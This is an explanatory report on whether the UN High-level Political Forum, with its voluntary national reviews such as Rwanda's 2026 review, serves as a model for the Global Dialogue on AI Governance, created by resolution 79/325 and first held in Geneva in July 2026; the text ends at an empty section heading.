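# The UN High-level Political Forum as a model for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

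## What did the UN's advisers compare to the High-level Political Forum, and what did governments adopt?

The High-level Political Forum on Sustainable Development (HLPF) is the United Nations' yearly meeting for follow-up and review of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that UN members adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. It normally meets in New York in July under the Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC), the main UN body that coordinates economic, social and development work. Governments can present voluntary national reviews there, which are reports on their own progress.

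*Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, proposed a regular policy dialogue on AI governance and, in a footnote, likened it to the HLPF. The UN had formed the Advisory Body in October 2023 to recommend ways of governing AI internationally. Its members served in a personal capacity, and the report was a majority consensus that did not commit every member to every point. On 26 August 2025 governments created such a meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, through resolution 79/325, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution does not mention the HLPF.

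### Recommendation 2

The Advisory Body first looked at which countries were missing from AI governance initiatives. It examined seven recent ones outside the UN, from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to the Seoul Ministerial Statement of 2024. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. Participation in the AI summits was also uneven. Brazil, China and Ireland endorsed the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 but not the Seoul statement six months later, while Mexico and New Zealand endorsed only the Seoul statement. The Advisory Body argued that the UN could provide a stable forum for discussion open to every government, but that having the UN govern all aspects of AI would be "impossible and undesirable" because states' interests diverge so much.

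Recommendation 2 was therefore for a dialogue of governments and other stakeholders, twice a year, "on the margins of existing meetings at the United Nations". In UN usage this means that organisers schedule a meeting beside a larger one, so that delegates who are already in town can attend both. The dialogue would have four purposes:

- sharing best practices that foster development and further human rights;
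- promoting common understandings of how public and private developers and users carry out governance measures, so that different countries' approaches can work together;
- voluntarily sharing significant AI incidents, meaning those that "stretched or exceeded the capacity of State agencies to respond";
- discussing the reports of an international scientific panel on AI, which the Advisory Body proposed in the same report.

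Paragraph 108 of the report suggests how the meetings might run. Governments might lead one part of each session, on national approaches, and another part might go to contributions from stakeholders, particularly technology companies and civil society. One of the two meetings each year could focus on opportunities across sectors and the other on trends in risk. Participants could be all UN members, a smaller rotating group balanced by region, or a mix of the two depending on the agenda. Policy workshops could address narrower problems, such as the threshold for mandatory reporting of AI incidents. A new AI office in the UN Secretariat could collect examples of laws, policies and institutions from around the world for participants to consider.

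The Advisory Body wrote nearly all of this in the conditional, since it was setting out options. It warned against fixing the format of participation while the technology and its politics were still changing.

### Footnote 28

The comparison with the HLPF appears in a footnote to the first item of paragraph 108, which covers location. In that item, the Advisory Body suggested holding the first sessions alongside existing events in New York, "such as the General Assembly", in Geneva and in the global South. The footnote mark directly follows the words "General Assembly". The note begins "Analogous to the high-level political forum in the context of the SDGs" and adds that the forum takes place under the auspices of ECOSOC. The same words appear as footnote 4 in the executive summary, again directly after a mention of the General Assembly as a possible setting. Neither passage develops the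 comparison further.

Taken at face value, this remark is about where the dialogue would meet and which UN organ would back it. The only fact the Advisory Body mentions about the HLPF is its parent body. Even on this reading the analogy is loose, because meeting on the margins of the General Assembly is a matter of scheduling, whereas the HLPF has a formal place in ECOSOC's calendar. According to the UN's *HLPF Contact* page, the three ministerial days of the 2026 forum were part of ECOSOC's High-level Segment.

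The Advisory Body could also have meant that governments should report on their AI policies at the dialogue, much as they report on the SDGs at the HLPF. The HLPF is known in large part for governments' reviews of their own progress, so a reader who knows the forum will think of them at once. Paragraph 108 also sets aside time for national approaches, which country presentations could easily fill.

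But the footnote is not attached to the proposal for national approaches, which is a separate item in the paragraph. Nor did the Advisory Body propose what a review would need, such as a report from each government, a timetable for presenting it or goals to judge it against. When the members wanted to borrow a function from another institution elsewhere in the document, they said so in the main text. For instance, they compared the link between their scientific panel and the dialogue to the link between the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change and the UN Climate Change Conference. It would be odd to leave a proposal as contentious as the review of national AI policies to a footnote about venues. The text supports the HLPF as a precedent for where the dialogue meets and which body it belongs to, and contains nothing about reviewing countries.

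### From the Compact to the resolution

UN members agreed to create the scientific panel and the dialogue in the Global Digital Compact, which the General Assembly adopted on 22 September 2024 as an annex to its Pact for the Future. They left the terms of reference to a later negotiation. The President of the General Assembly asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to lead that negotiation, according to Digital Watch's *Co-facilitators appointed to lead GDC-related process on defining AI Scientific Panel*.

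The two co-facilitators first consulted governments and stakeholders in January and February 2025 and gathered the results in the UN's *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), dated 28 February. The paper envisaged a dialogue at least once a year alongside existing UN meetings, "including in New York and Geneva". It did not mention the HLPF.

The first full text, or zero draft, followed on 19 March. Hosein Badran quoted its main paragraphs on a mailing list of ICANN (2025), the organisation that coordinates internet domain names, and noted that governments seemed to be heading for a new forum separate from the UN's existing Internet Governance Forum. Under the draft, the first Dialogue would meet in New York in September 2025 and the second in Geneva in 2026. Heads of state and government gather in New York each September for the General Assembly, so of all the drafts,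 this one came closest to the setting in the Advisory Body's footnote. CADE, a civil society project on digital governance, summarised the draft in *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). Neither that summary nor the paragraphs Badran quoted refer to the HLPF.

Revision 1, dated 15 May, would have created a "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly that would meet twice a year and choose the date and place of the Dialogue. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) reports that the first Dialogue would take place in 2026 alongside AI for Good, the summit of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency. CADE's later article, *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), instead gives revision 1's target year as 2025. Neither article mentions the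 HLPF, but as summaries they may have left out a passing reference in the draft.

In the UN texts, the venues stayed the same from revision 2 onwards. Revision 2, dated 4 June, named AI for Good for 2026 and the yearly UN forum on science, technology and innovation for the SDGs (the STI Forum) for 2027. It no longer included the "Plenary on AI". Revision 3 added the alternation between Geneva and New York, and revision 4 kept it. None of these three revisions mentions the HLPF.

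| Text | How often | Where | Written result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory Body, September 2024 | Twice a year | Beside UN meetings in New York, Geneva and the global South | Not specified |
| Elements paper, 28 February 2025 | At least once a year | Beside UN meetings, including in New York and Geneva | Non-binding outputs |
| Zero draft, 19 March | Once a year | New York in September 2025, Geneva in 2026 | Co-Chairs' summary |
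| Revision 1, 15 May | Once a year | AI for Good in 2026 | Summary; in New York years, consultations on a General Assembly declaration |
| Revision 2, 4 June | Once a year, up to two days | AI for Good in 2026, STI Forum in 2027 | Summary; a chapter on AI in the review of the Compact |
| Revision 3, 24 June | Same | Same, alternating between Geneva and New York | Summary; a separate General Assembly resolution |
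| Revision 4, 17 July | Same | Same | Summary; a negotiated declaration |
| Resolution 79/325, 26 August | Same | Same | Summary; consultations on "common understandings" |

The negotiators did not explain in the drafts why they moved the first Dialogue from the General Assembly's September session to an ITU summit the following July. Time may have been one reason, since by June only three months remained. Money may have been another, as Badran had already wondered where the funds for a new forum would come from, and from revision 2 onwards the texts provide for secretariat support only within existing resources. The negotiators kept only a launch event in September 2025, an informal meeting during the General Assembly's high-level week.

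The best-documented disagreement was over the last column of the table. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) describes the separate resolution in revision 3 as contentious, and the change from a negotiated declaration to consultations as the most significant between revision 4 and the final text.

The Advisory Body had named AI for Good in paragraph 108, but only as one of several existing events that could supplement the formal sessions. Governments made it the host of the first formal session. They still kept part of the footnote's idea, because a principal UN organ is behind the new meeting. The Dialogue meets under the authority of the General Assembly, as Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* points out, and not under ECOSOC.

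### The STI Forum and the HLPF

The STI Forum is separate from the HLPF but contributes to it. The UN General Assembly created the forum in 2015 in paragraph 70 of the 2030 Agenda, the resolution that contains the SDGs, as part of a mechanism for using technology to help achieve the goals. The President of ECOSOC convenes it each year, and its organisers align its theme with the HLPF's. Its two Co-Chairs write a summary, which the President of ECOSOC formally sends to the HLPF, as with the May 2024 forum (UN, 2024).

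In 2027 the Dialogue will meet in New York on 3 and 4 May, and the STI Forum will follow on 5 and 6 May, according to the UN page on the forum. The HLPF meets in July. Delegates can take what they heard at the Dialogue into the STI Forum the next day, and some of it may reach the HLPF through the STI Forum's summary. This indirect link to the HLPF is the only one that remains. Resolution 79/325 directs the Dialogue's own summaries towards the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in the General Assembly's eighty-second session, and does not provide for sending them to the HLPF.

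In 2026 the two meetings were in different cities, with the HLPF opening in New York on 7 July, the second day of the first Dialogue in Geneva. But the General Assembly wrote that the two named venues apply "initially", and its general rule requires only that the Dialogue be held alongside existing relevant UN meetings, alternating between the two cities. A later New York session could therefore be held alongside the HLPF without changing that rule, although no government has to propose it.

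### What changed between the report and the resolution

The Advisory Body proposed two meetings a year, one on opportunities and one on risks, but governments decided that the Dialogue would meet once a year for up to two days. Paragraph 4 of the resolution lists seven subjects for the meeting, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source models. The resolution omits the separate portion for national approaches that the Advisory Body proposed. Paragraph 5 provides for a plenary with a high-level governmental segment, a presentation of the scientific panel's annual report and thematic discussions. Ministers may use the governmental segment to describe what their countries are doing, but the resolution does not call for this.

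The sharing of AI incidents was already missing from the elements paper's list of functions in February 2025, and the final mandate did not restore it. A month after the adoption, however, UN publicity still listed the sharing of significant AI incidents as one of the Dialogue's purposes, in terms close to those of Recommendation 2 (UN Geneva, 2025). A government can still raise an incident under the heading of safe and secure systems, but the mandate does not include the invitation to do so that the Advisory Body had wanted.

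The negotiators also excluded military AI, though more gradually. The Advisory Body had listed the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs as one of the bodies that could brief the dialogue, in its case on regulating AI in military systems. In revision 3, the negotiators wrote that the resolution focused on the non-military domain. In revision 4, they extended this limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue, and the General Assembly kept that wording.

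The SDGs, by contrast, became more central. The Advisory Body treated them as one possible topic and as part of the dialogue's normative foundation. The elements paper and the zero draft listed AI's contribution to the goals as one function among several. Revision 2 made it the aim of the whole Dialogue, and the final text has the same structure, with governments and stakeholders discussing AI governance "with a view to" enabling AI to contribute to the SDGs and closing digital divides. The Dialogue therefore ended up closer to the HLPF in subject than the Advisory Body had proposed, but it lost the place beside the General Assembly that had prompted the comparison. The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus. According to the UN record of the meeting, Iraq, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, stressed the SDGs and the need for "robust capacity-building".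 Denmark, speaking for the European Union, emphasized the independence of the scientific panel and the role of non-governmental participants in the Dialogue.

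## How does the High-level Political Forum review countries, and what has it achieved?

The HLPF replaced the Commission on Sustainable Development, which governments had set up after the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro to follow up on what they agreed there. The Commission had 53 elected members. Environment ministers came to its meetings, but finance and planning ministers mostly stayed away. Its 2007 and 2011 sessions ended without an agreed text. At a second Rio conference in 2012, governments decided to replace it with a forum for all countries, and the General Assembly endorsed the decision in resolution 66/288.

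The UN General Assembly set the forum's rules a year later in *Format and organizational aspects of the high-level political forum on sustainable development* (2013), its resolution 67/290. Every year the President of ECOSOC convenes the forum for eight days, three of them for ministers. Every four years heads of state and government meet for two days under the General Assembly. They held summits on the SDGs in September 2019 and September 2023, and the next is due in 2027. Both kinds of meeting end with a negotiated declaration. Governments must make "every effort" to reach consensus, but they can vote at the yearly meeting, which follows the procedure of ECOSOC's functional commissions.

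In resolution 70/1, the 2030 Agenda, the Assembly gave the forum the central role in following up the goals and their 169 targets worldwide. Statisticians track the targets with a little over 230 indicators, such as the share of people who have electricity. Under the first of the resolution's nine principles for follow-up and review, as International IDEA's *Democracy and 2030 Agenda* explains, the reviews are voluntary and each country leads its own. In 2016, in resolution 70/299, the Assembly decided which goals the forum would examine in depth each year, so that it would cover them all within a four-year cycle.

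These thematic reviews deal with the world as a whole. In 2026 they covered the goals on water, energy, industry, cities and, as in every year, partnerships. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reports on UN meetings, describes the water session in its *Summary report, 7–15 July 2026* (2026). A panel that included the UN's special envoy on water and a World Bank director spoke first, and delegates then described their own experiences, for instance with rivers that cross borders. Nobody assessed a particular country; that happens, if at all, in the voluntary national reviews.

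### Rwanda's third review

UN ambassadors in New York were sent a letter dated 31 July 2025 about the following year's reviews. The Permanent Mission of Rwanda to the United Nations (2025) replied on 29 September with a short note to the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (DESA). The mission wrote that Rwanda was interested in presenting, without giving reasons, which were not required.

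Governments then do most of the work at home. The United Nations' *Handbook for preparation of Voluntary National Reviews* (2025) explains the steps, and the UN holds workshops for countries that have volunteered. More than 85 participants from 23 presenting countries attended the second workshop for 2026, held in Brasília in April, according to IISD's *Second VNR workshop aids peer-to-peer learning ahead of HLPF 2026* (2026). Rwanda's finance minister, Yusuf Murangwa, later told the forum that his government had consulted state and non-state institutions and gathered data on 148 indicators, going back to 2015–16.

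The UN Development Programme's *Sustainable Development Goals Research Gaps Brief* (April 2026) describes strong overall progress in Rwanda but slowing progress on climate resilience, decent work and inequality. It also notes that figures were lacking at district level and for vulnerable groups.

Written reports were due on 8 June, according to IISD's *UN compiles main messages from 2026 VNRs ahead of HLPF* (2026). Rwanda's report covered the five goals under discussion that year, as well as gender equality and other topics. It also showed that spending on the SDGs was about 8% of GDP in 2024/25, and that Rwanda would need to spend between 12% and 21% a year to meet the goals by 2030, according to a local news account, Umunota's *Rwanda needs up to 21% of GDP to achieve Sustainable Development Goals*.

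Murangwa presented the review on the afternoon of 15 July 2026, the forum's last day, on a panel with Egypt's planning minister. According to a machine-made transcript (United Nations, 2026), each minister had ten minutes, and Murangwa spent most of his on results. He reported that poverty had fallen from 39.8% in 2017 to 27.4% in 2024, and that 84.6% of households used electricity as their main source of lighting. He also listed problems, including declining development finance, youth unemployment and climate risks.

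Nine speakers then had two minutes each to question the two countries. The three governments that questioned Rwanda all congratulated it and asked for advice. Côte d'Ivoire asked how Rwanda had persuaded donors to follow its priorities, Jamaica asked how it had moved households out of dangerous areas, and Botswana asked what it had gained from a single financing framework. The Women's Major Group, one of the recognised groups through which civil society takes part in the forum, was more critical. Its representative said that rural poverty was nearly double the urban rate. She asked how the government would protect the independence of civil society under a 2024 law that gives the authorities broad discretion over organisations' leadership and operations. She also asked when to expect a living wage policy and how official SDG monitoring would use data from citizens.

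Murangwa had five minutes for his replies. He answered the governments in some detail, telling Jamaica, for example, that people who move also need their livelihoods protected. He told the Women's Major Group that the government considered civil society a very important partner and appreciated its work, but he did not mention the law, the wage policy or the data. There was no second round of questions. The chair congratulated both countries and paused the meeting.

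Rwanda had no further duty to the forum after that. *Rwanda Presents Third Voluntary National Review on Progress Towards the 2030 Agenda* (MINECOFIN, 2026), which the finance ministry published the same day, repeats the achievements and invites investment but leaves out the exchange with civil society. The government can choose whether and when to return to these questions in a fourth review.

### Who checks the report?

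No UN body verifies a voluntary national review. Resolution 67/290 calls the reviews "State-led" and does not provide for inspectors, ratings or recommendations to the country. The UN Secretariat compiles the governments' own main messages before the forum, and DESA writes a synthesis afterwards.

Outside scrutiny is therefore voluntary, and a government can present its review without inviting comment or citing independent measurements. Civil society groups write parallel "spotlight" reports, and a yearly study by several of them compares these with the official versions, as IISD's *CSOs identify good practice in SDG implementation, VNR reporting* (2025) describes. Some governments invite comment themselves. The Norwegian Government's *Voluntary National Review 2026 Norway* (2026) includes messages from young people and from Brazil, Finland and Tanzania, which had taken part in a peer dialogue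 on the review. Governments can also cite independent measurements. Twelve of the 36 reviews in 2026 referred to the work of the UN Sustainable Development Solutions Network, mostly its index of countries' SDG performance, according to SDSN (2026).

### Ten years of reviews

Participation has been very high for a voluntary exercise. By July 2025, 191 countries and the European Union had presented reviews, according to *A decade of accountability*, a study by Forus, a global network of civil society organisations. UN DESA's *New Insights from the 2025 HLPF* (2025) puts the total at 402 reviews and says that 150 countries had presented at least twice. The 36 reviews of 2026 bring the total to 438, and all came from countries that had presented before. Twelve countries presented for the second time, twenty for the third, three for the fourth and Uruguay for the fifth. The United States has never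 presented a review.

The number of reviews each year has fallen, from 47 in both 2019 and 2020 to 35 in 2025. Forus asks whether governments now give the reviews less priority or lack the staff and money for them. The decline may matter less than it seems, since most countries are now repeating a review they have already done once or twice.

The UN Committee for Development Policy, a group of independent experts who advise ECOSOC, analysed the content of countries' reports every year from 2018 to 2022 and then combined its findings. In its *Analysis of the voluntary National reviews* (2023), the committee welcomed considerable improvements but was still concerned that countries were not learning enough from one another's reviews. It proposed a "version 2" with less description and more analysis of what had succeeded, what had failed and why. A year earlier, in its *Analysis of the 2021 voluntary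 national reviews* (2022), it had asked for room in the process for independent input, including shadow reports. Governments have not made either change compulsory.

### Effects at home and effects on the goals

In *The High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development* (2015), Kenneth Abbott and Steven Bernstein noted that the forum had no authority to compel governments and no money to offer them, so it would have to work by "orchestration". This means enlisting other bodies, such as UN agencies and civil society networks, and steering them by persuasion and support. Marianne Beisheim and Felicitas Fritzsche found in *The UN High-Level Political Forum on Sustainable Development* (2022) that the forum played this role only in part.

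The Forum's means are modest. Its 2026 session received more than 50 contributions from UN commissions and other intergovernmental bodies, the kind of material an orchestrator would use. From 2016 the Secretariat combined such contributions into a synthesis for delegates, but IISD's *ECOSOC commissions, intergovernmental bodies provide inputs to HLPF 2026* (2026) reports that this stopped in May 2025 because the UN was short of cash.

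The broadest assessment covers the SDGs in general. *Scientific evidence on the political impact of the Sustainable Development Goals* (2022), by Frank Biermann and colleagues in *Nature Sustainability*, drew on more than 3,000 studies. It concluded that the goals had changed how governments and others talk about sustainable development and had some effect on institutions and policies, but that new laws and changes in government spending were rare. The evidence ended in 2021, so it covers only about the first third of the period to 2030, and it cannot separate the forum's effect from that of the goals.

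More recent signs of change at home come mostly from governments themselves. In 2026, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, Italy and Saudi Arabia reported that they were using the SDGs to coordinate ministries, while Guinea-Bissau, Mozambique and Brazil reported that the goals guided their national budgets. Kiribati said that its review informed budget planning and that officials reported on the follow-up to cabinet. Kiribati's example is the most useful for judging the forum because it concerns the review itself, whereas a government could align its budget with the SDGs without taking part in the forum.

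Statistics have improved too. The share of SDG indicators for which at least half of countries regularly produce data rose from 35% in 2016 to 69% in 2025, according to UN figures reported by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The reviews probably helped, since ministers who have to present figures have a reason to ask for them. Years of work by statistical offices and UN agencies also contributed.

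It is much harder to find an effect on the outcomes the goals are about. DSIOP's *No One Left Behind* (2026), by a confederation of Dominican sisters that follows the forum, reports that 15% of the targets are on track, 21% are making moderate progress, 49% are moving too slowly and 15% are below their 2015 level. A UN official gave consistent figures at the close of the 2026 forum. These figures do not prove that the reviews failed, because the pandemic, wars and falling aid all set countries back. Official development assistance fell by 23.1% in 2025 alone. Nearly every country has presented a review, so there is also no good comparison group. But after ten years and more than 400 reviews, nobody has shown that presenting one makes a country reach its targets sooner.

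### Criticisms and reforms

The most common complaint is that governments choose their own evidence. Forus' *Ten Years of Agenda 2030* (2025) judges the whole process by its accountability and questions whether the reviews can still rescue the SDGs. Many governments reply that they never agreed to be accountable to outsiders. Paraguay told the 2026 forum that follow-up and review is voluntary and that states produce their reviews in exercising their sovereign rights. A more persuasive defence is that some governments are frank without being forced to be. In 2026 Moldova said its progress on health and cities had reversed, Switzerland said it was moving too slowly to meet its own 2030 targets, and Kiribati said poverty rates had stagnated and suicide rates had risen. Even so, readers cannot tell from a review alone what a government has left out.

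Time is also short. In 2026 the forum heard all 36 countries on four days, with ten presentations on each of the two busiest. Defenders say the presentation is the smallest part of the exercise. Egypt's minister told the forum that his government used its review to inform planning and spending all year round. That may well be true of Egypt, but delegates and civil society groups still have two minutes to ask about the review.

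Civil society's access is better in New York than in many capitals. Under resolution 67/290, its representatives may attend all official meetings, speak, submit documents and make recommendations, which is generous by UN standards. Each government decides how to involve civil society at home. More than 30,000 Brazilians took part in conferences that fed into their country's 2026 review. At the same forum, Guinea-Bissau was asked about its disregard of civil society and the protection of human rights defenders, and replied that all groups enjoyed freedom of speech. The EU regretted that the 2026 declaration contained new caveats on participation, which it thought would weaken the role of stakeholders.

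Follow-up is the weakest part of the review process. In Rwanda's case, as is typical, no one at the forum was assigned to return to the unanswered questions. In their 2026 declaration, ministers encouraged countries to "consider strengthening follow-up" so that recommendations lead to concrete support. The wording is cautious and leaves open who would make the recommendations.

Governments have so far preferred to reform the reviews by adding voluntary exchanges around them. The UN and its partners hold informal "VNR Labs" during the forum, which allow more time for discussion. In 2025 Germany started a peer-learning process in which presenting countries discuss their reviews with one another. Six countries took part that year and fourteen in 2026, including Brazil, Egypt, Norway and Somalia but not Rwanda (IISD, 2026). At an event on the process, the Swiss state secretary Markus Reubi called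 the reviews one of the forum's main achievements and said that peer learning had deepened countries' understanding of the methods. The process responds to the Committee for Development Policy's concern about mutual learning, but not to its request for shadow reports.

### The declarations of 2025 and 2026

The General Assembly also tried to improve the ministerial declaration. In resolution 75/290 B, adopted in 2021, it said the text should be concise, focused and action-oriented, but the 2025 declaration had 130 paragraphs.

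In 2024 governments voted on disputed paragraphs of the declaration and then adopted the whole text without a vote. In 2025 they rejected all the proposed amendments, but the United States made the unusual request for a vote on the entire declaration, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 14–23 July 2025* (2025). The declaration passed by 154 votes to 2, with the United States and Israel against and Iran and Paraguay abstaining (United Nations, 2025). The United States had already told the General Assembly in March that it rejected the 2030 Agenda and the SDGs altogether.

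In 2026 governments voted on two parts of the declaration. The developing countries of the Group of 77 and China proposed deleting a reference to the UAE Consensus, the 2023 climate agreement that called for a transition away from fossil fuels. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 54, with 12 abstentions, although some developing countries, including Colombia and the United Arab Emirates, defended the agreement. Israel then proposed deleting a paragraph on peace and sustainable development, which the forum kept by 113 votes to 1, with 34 abstentions. Nobody asked for a vote on the whole text, and governments adopted the amended declaration without one. Several of them dissociated themselves from individual paragraphs afterwards. The United States made no statement at the closing meeting.

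The new declaration had 65 paragraphs, half as many as the year before, but still took three months and six full readings to negotiate. Australia, speaking also for Canada and New Zealand, said the negotiations had been too long and disruptive, and the result was not the concise text they had wanted. The declaration is not binding, which Iran and others emphasized after joining in its adoption.

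## How does the Global Dialogue work, and which of the forum's features does it have?

Under UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, two Co-Chairs write a summary of each session of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance themselves. The first session ended without a declaration for governments to negotiate or vote on. The Co-Chairs also choose the main topics, and the President of the General Assembly appoints a new pair for every session, one from a developing country and one from a developed country.

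The resolution also created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), whose 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN employees cannot join. Every year the Scientific Panel writes a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and presents it at the Dialogue.

Neither body has a budget of its own. The resolution provides for secretariat support "within existing resources", so in practice the ITU, UNESCO, the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and the Secretary-General's office share the work. Travel support for participants from developing countries depends on voluntary contributions, which the UN has to make public. For 2026 it lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry.

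### Preparing the first session

The Co-Chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They spent eight months consulting governments and others, and received 1,532 written submissions by the 30 April deadline. More than half came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

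ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group whose submissions put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. More than 500 submissions asked for the process to continue after July. People who write to a UN consultation are likely to want more of it, so this is weak evidence of wider demand.

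In January, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned against "two days of scripted national statements". The organisers partly avoided this. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* scheduled national statements only on the first day and kept the second afternoon for exchanges between governments and stakeholders. But the final programme gave 90 minutes of that afternoon to more national statements, and the chair used that time to continue with the previous day's list of speakers.

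### Geneva, 6 and 7 July 2026

By the UN's count, 163 countries sent delegations and more than 3,000 people took part, including six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. In his closing speech, Tammsaar gave 4,200 as the number of people who had registered, and some accounts use that figure for attendance.

The organisers grouped the resolution's seven subjects into four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, AI divides between countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights. A government and a non-governmental participant co-chaired the discussion of each theme. There were also 59 side events.

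On the first morning of the Dialogue, the Scientific Panel presented its preliminary report, which it had published on 1 July. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) highlights the report's finding that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. The panel also found that AI agents' capacity for software tasks was doubling roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. Its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

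According to the machine-made transcript of the first day, the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, the panel member Song Haitao said that his working group could hardly measure the real impact of AI governance on a company or a country, and that it lacked evidence from the global South. Governments reviewing their SDG progress at the HLPF can draw on agreed indicators, but they have agreed on none for AI.

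Each country had three minutes for its national statement, while heads of state and government and speakers for groups of countries had five. The microphone switched off automatically when the time ran out. Rwanda's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, addressed the Dialogue on 7 July, eight days before the country's finance minister presented its voluntary national review at the HLPF. She mentioned a national AI policy, a data protection law and a new national AI agency, and called for infrastructure, skills and financing. The United Nations' transcript of the second day, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, shows that the chair then thanked her and gave the floor to Iraq.

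Nobody asked Ingabire what the new agency would do or how well the data protection law was working. The Dialogue also does not require governments to submit a report that delegates could read beforehand. At the HLPF, a civil society representative could at least question Rwanda's finance minister in public, although he did not answer her questions. The thematic discussions in Geneva allowed more exchange, but they covered subjects rather than individual countries.

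### The United States, China and the Group of 77

CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* reports that the United States was absent from the Dialogue's launch in September 2025, and quotes Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as rejecting "centralized control and global governance" of AI. His office sent a senior adviser, Katie Strickland, to the Geneva session. She said that only voluntary cooperation between government and industry was agile enough to keep AI secure, and she hoped that the spread of American AI would become an occasion for "bilateral diplomacy". She did not mention the Dialogue or the UN before her time ran out.

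China's ambassador in Geneva, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. In the discussion on AI divides, he also said that countries had a right to choose AI products without being forced to take sides, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026). China is also working outside the UN. Later in July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai.

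Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called AI "first and foremost a development issue" and asked for permanent capacity-building and new sources of finance. It also wanted the Dialogue to connect discussion with implementation instead of only exchanging views.

### What came out of the session

In their summary, the Co-Chairs identified four areas of "emerging convergence". The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives them at some length:

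- AI holds great promise for development, provided that countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, so sustained investment and cooperation are essential.
- Governments and developers must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life cycle of AI systems.
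- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive platform for cooperation.

Few governments, if any, would object to any of these. None sets a task or a deadline, and none deals specifically with the safety of the most capable systems, even though most non-governmental groups had put safety first in their submissions.

In May 2026 the UN launched the Partnerships Hub, a voluntary showcase where governments, companies and other organisations can publicise their work on the four themes. It had more than 350 entries for the first session. These include commitments, announcements and initiatives, so the total does not show how many new promises were made, or how many were made because of the Dialogue.

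Secretary-General António Guterres called for an AI Child Safety Pledge at the opening. Under the pledge, companies would test any system that children can access for risks to them, prevent it from generating sexual images of children, and connect children in distress to human support. He also promised recommendations for a Global Fund for AI, which several developing countries welcomed.

The session also heard a progress report from UN agencies. In December 2025 the General Assembly had asked the UN's inter-agency working group on AI to map the UN system's capacity-building work and report to the Dialogue. The group found 623 initiatives across 66 UN entities, but only 87 of the initiatives involved more than one entity. This report was the closest the session came to an HLPF review because it gave figures and acknowledged a weakness, although it was UN agencies, not governments, that reported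 on their own work.

### The two bodies compared

| | HLPF | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Parent organ | Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) every year; General Assembly every four years | General Assembly |
| Length | Eight days a year, three of them for ministers | Up to two days a year |
| National reviews | Voluntary; 36 in 2026 | None; governments can make short statements |
| Agreed targets | 169 targets under the 17 SDGs | None of its own |
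| Scientific input | Global Sustainable Development Report, every four years | Scientific Panel's report, every year |
| Non-governmental participants | May speak at all official meetings and question presenting countries | Speak in plenary and thematic discussions; co-chaired the latter in 2026 |
| Outcome text | Negotiated declaration | Co-Chairs' summary; for 2027, also consultations on "common understandings" |
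| Secretariat | UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs | Four UN offices jointly |

Most features the two bodies share are common to many UN meetings. Ministers give speeches, civil society has some time to speak, and organisers hold side events during lunch breaks. The link to the SDGs is also common, since UN bodies relate much of their work to them. The Dialogue's format is closer to that of the STI Forum, which also lasts two days and ends with a summary by two Co-Chairs.

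The HLPF is distinctive because it combines voluntary national reviews with goals that every government has adopted. Its four-year cycle covers every goal. The Dialogue has no such reviews or goals, and its Co-Chairs choose the main topics for each session. A minister can describe a national AI policy there, as Ingabire did, but ministers do this at almost every UN conference.

The Dialogue offers more than the HLPF in two respects: scientific input and the role of non-governmental participants in chairing discussions. A group of independent scientists writes the HLPF's Global Sustainable Development Report only every four years, which would be far too slow for AI. The chairing role is not guaranteed, because the resolution does not require it and the organisers decide on the format each year. Global Partners Digital rates the Dialogue as only "partly open", with medium barriers to meaningful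 participation by civil society.

### Assessments of the first session

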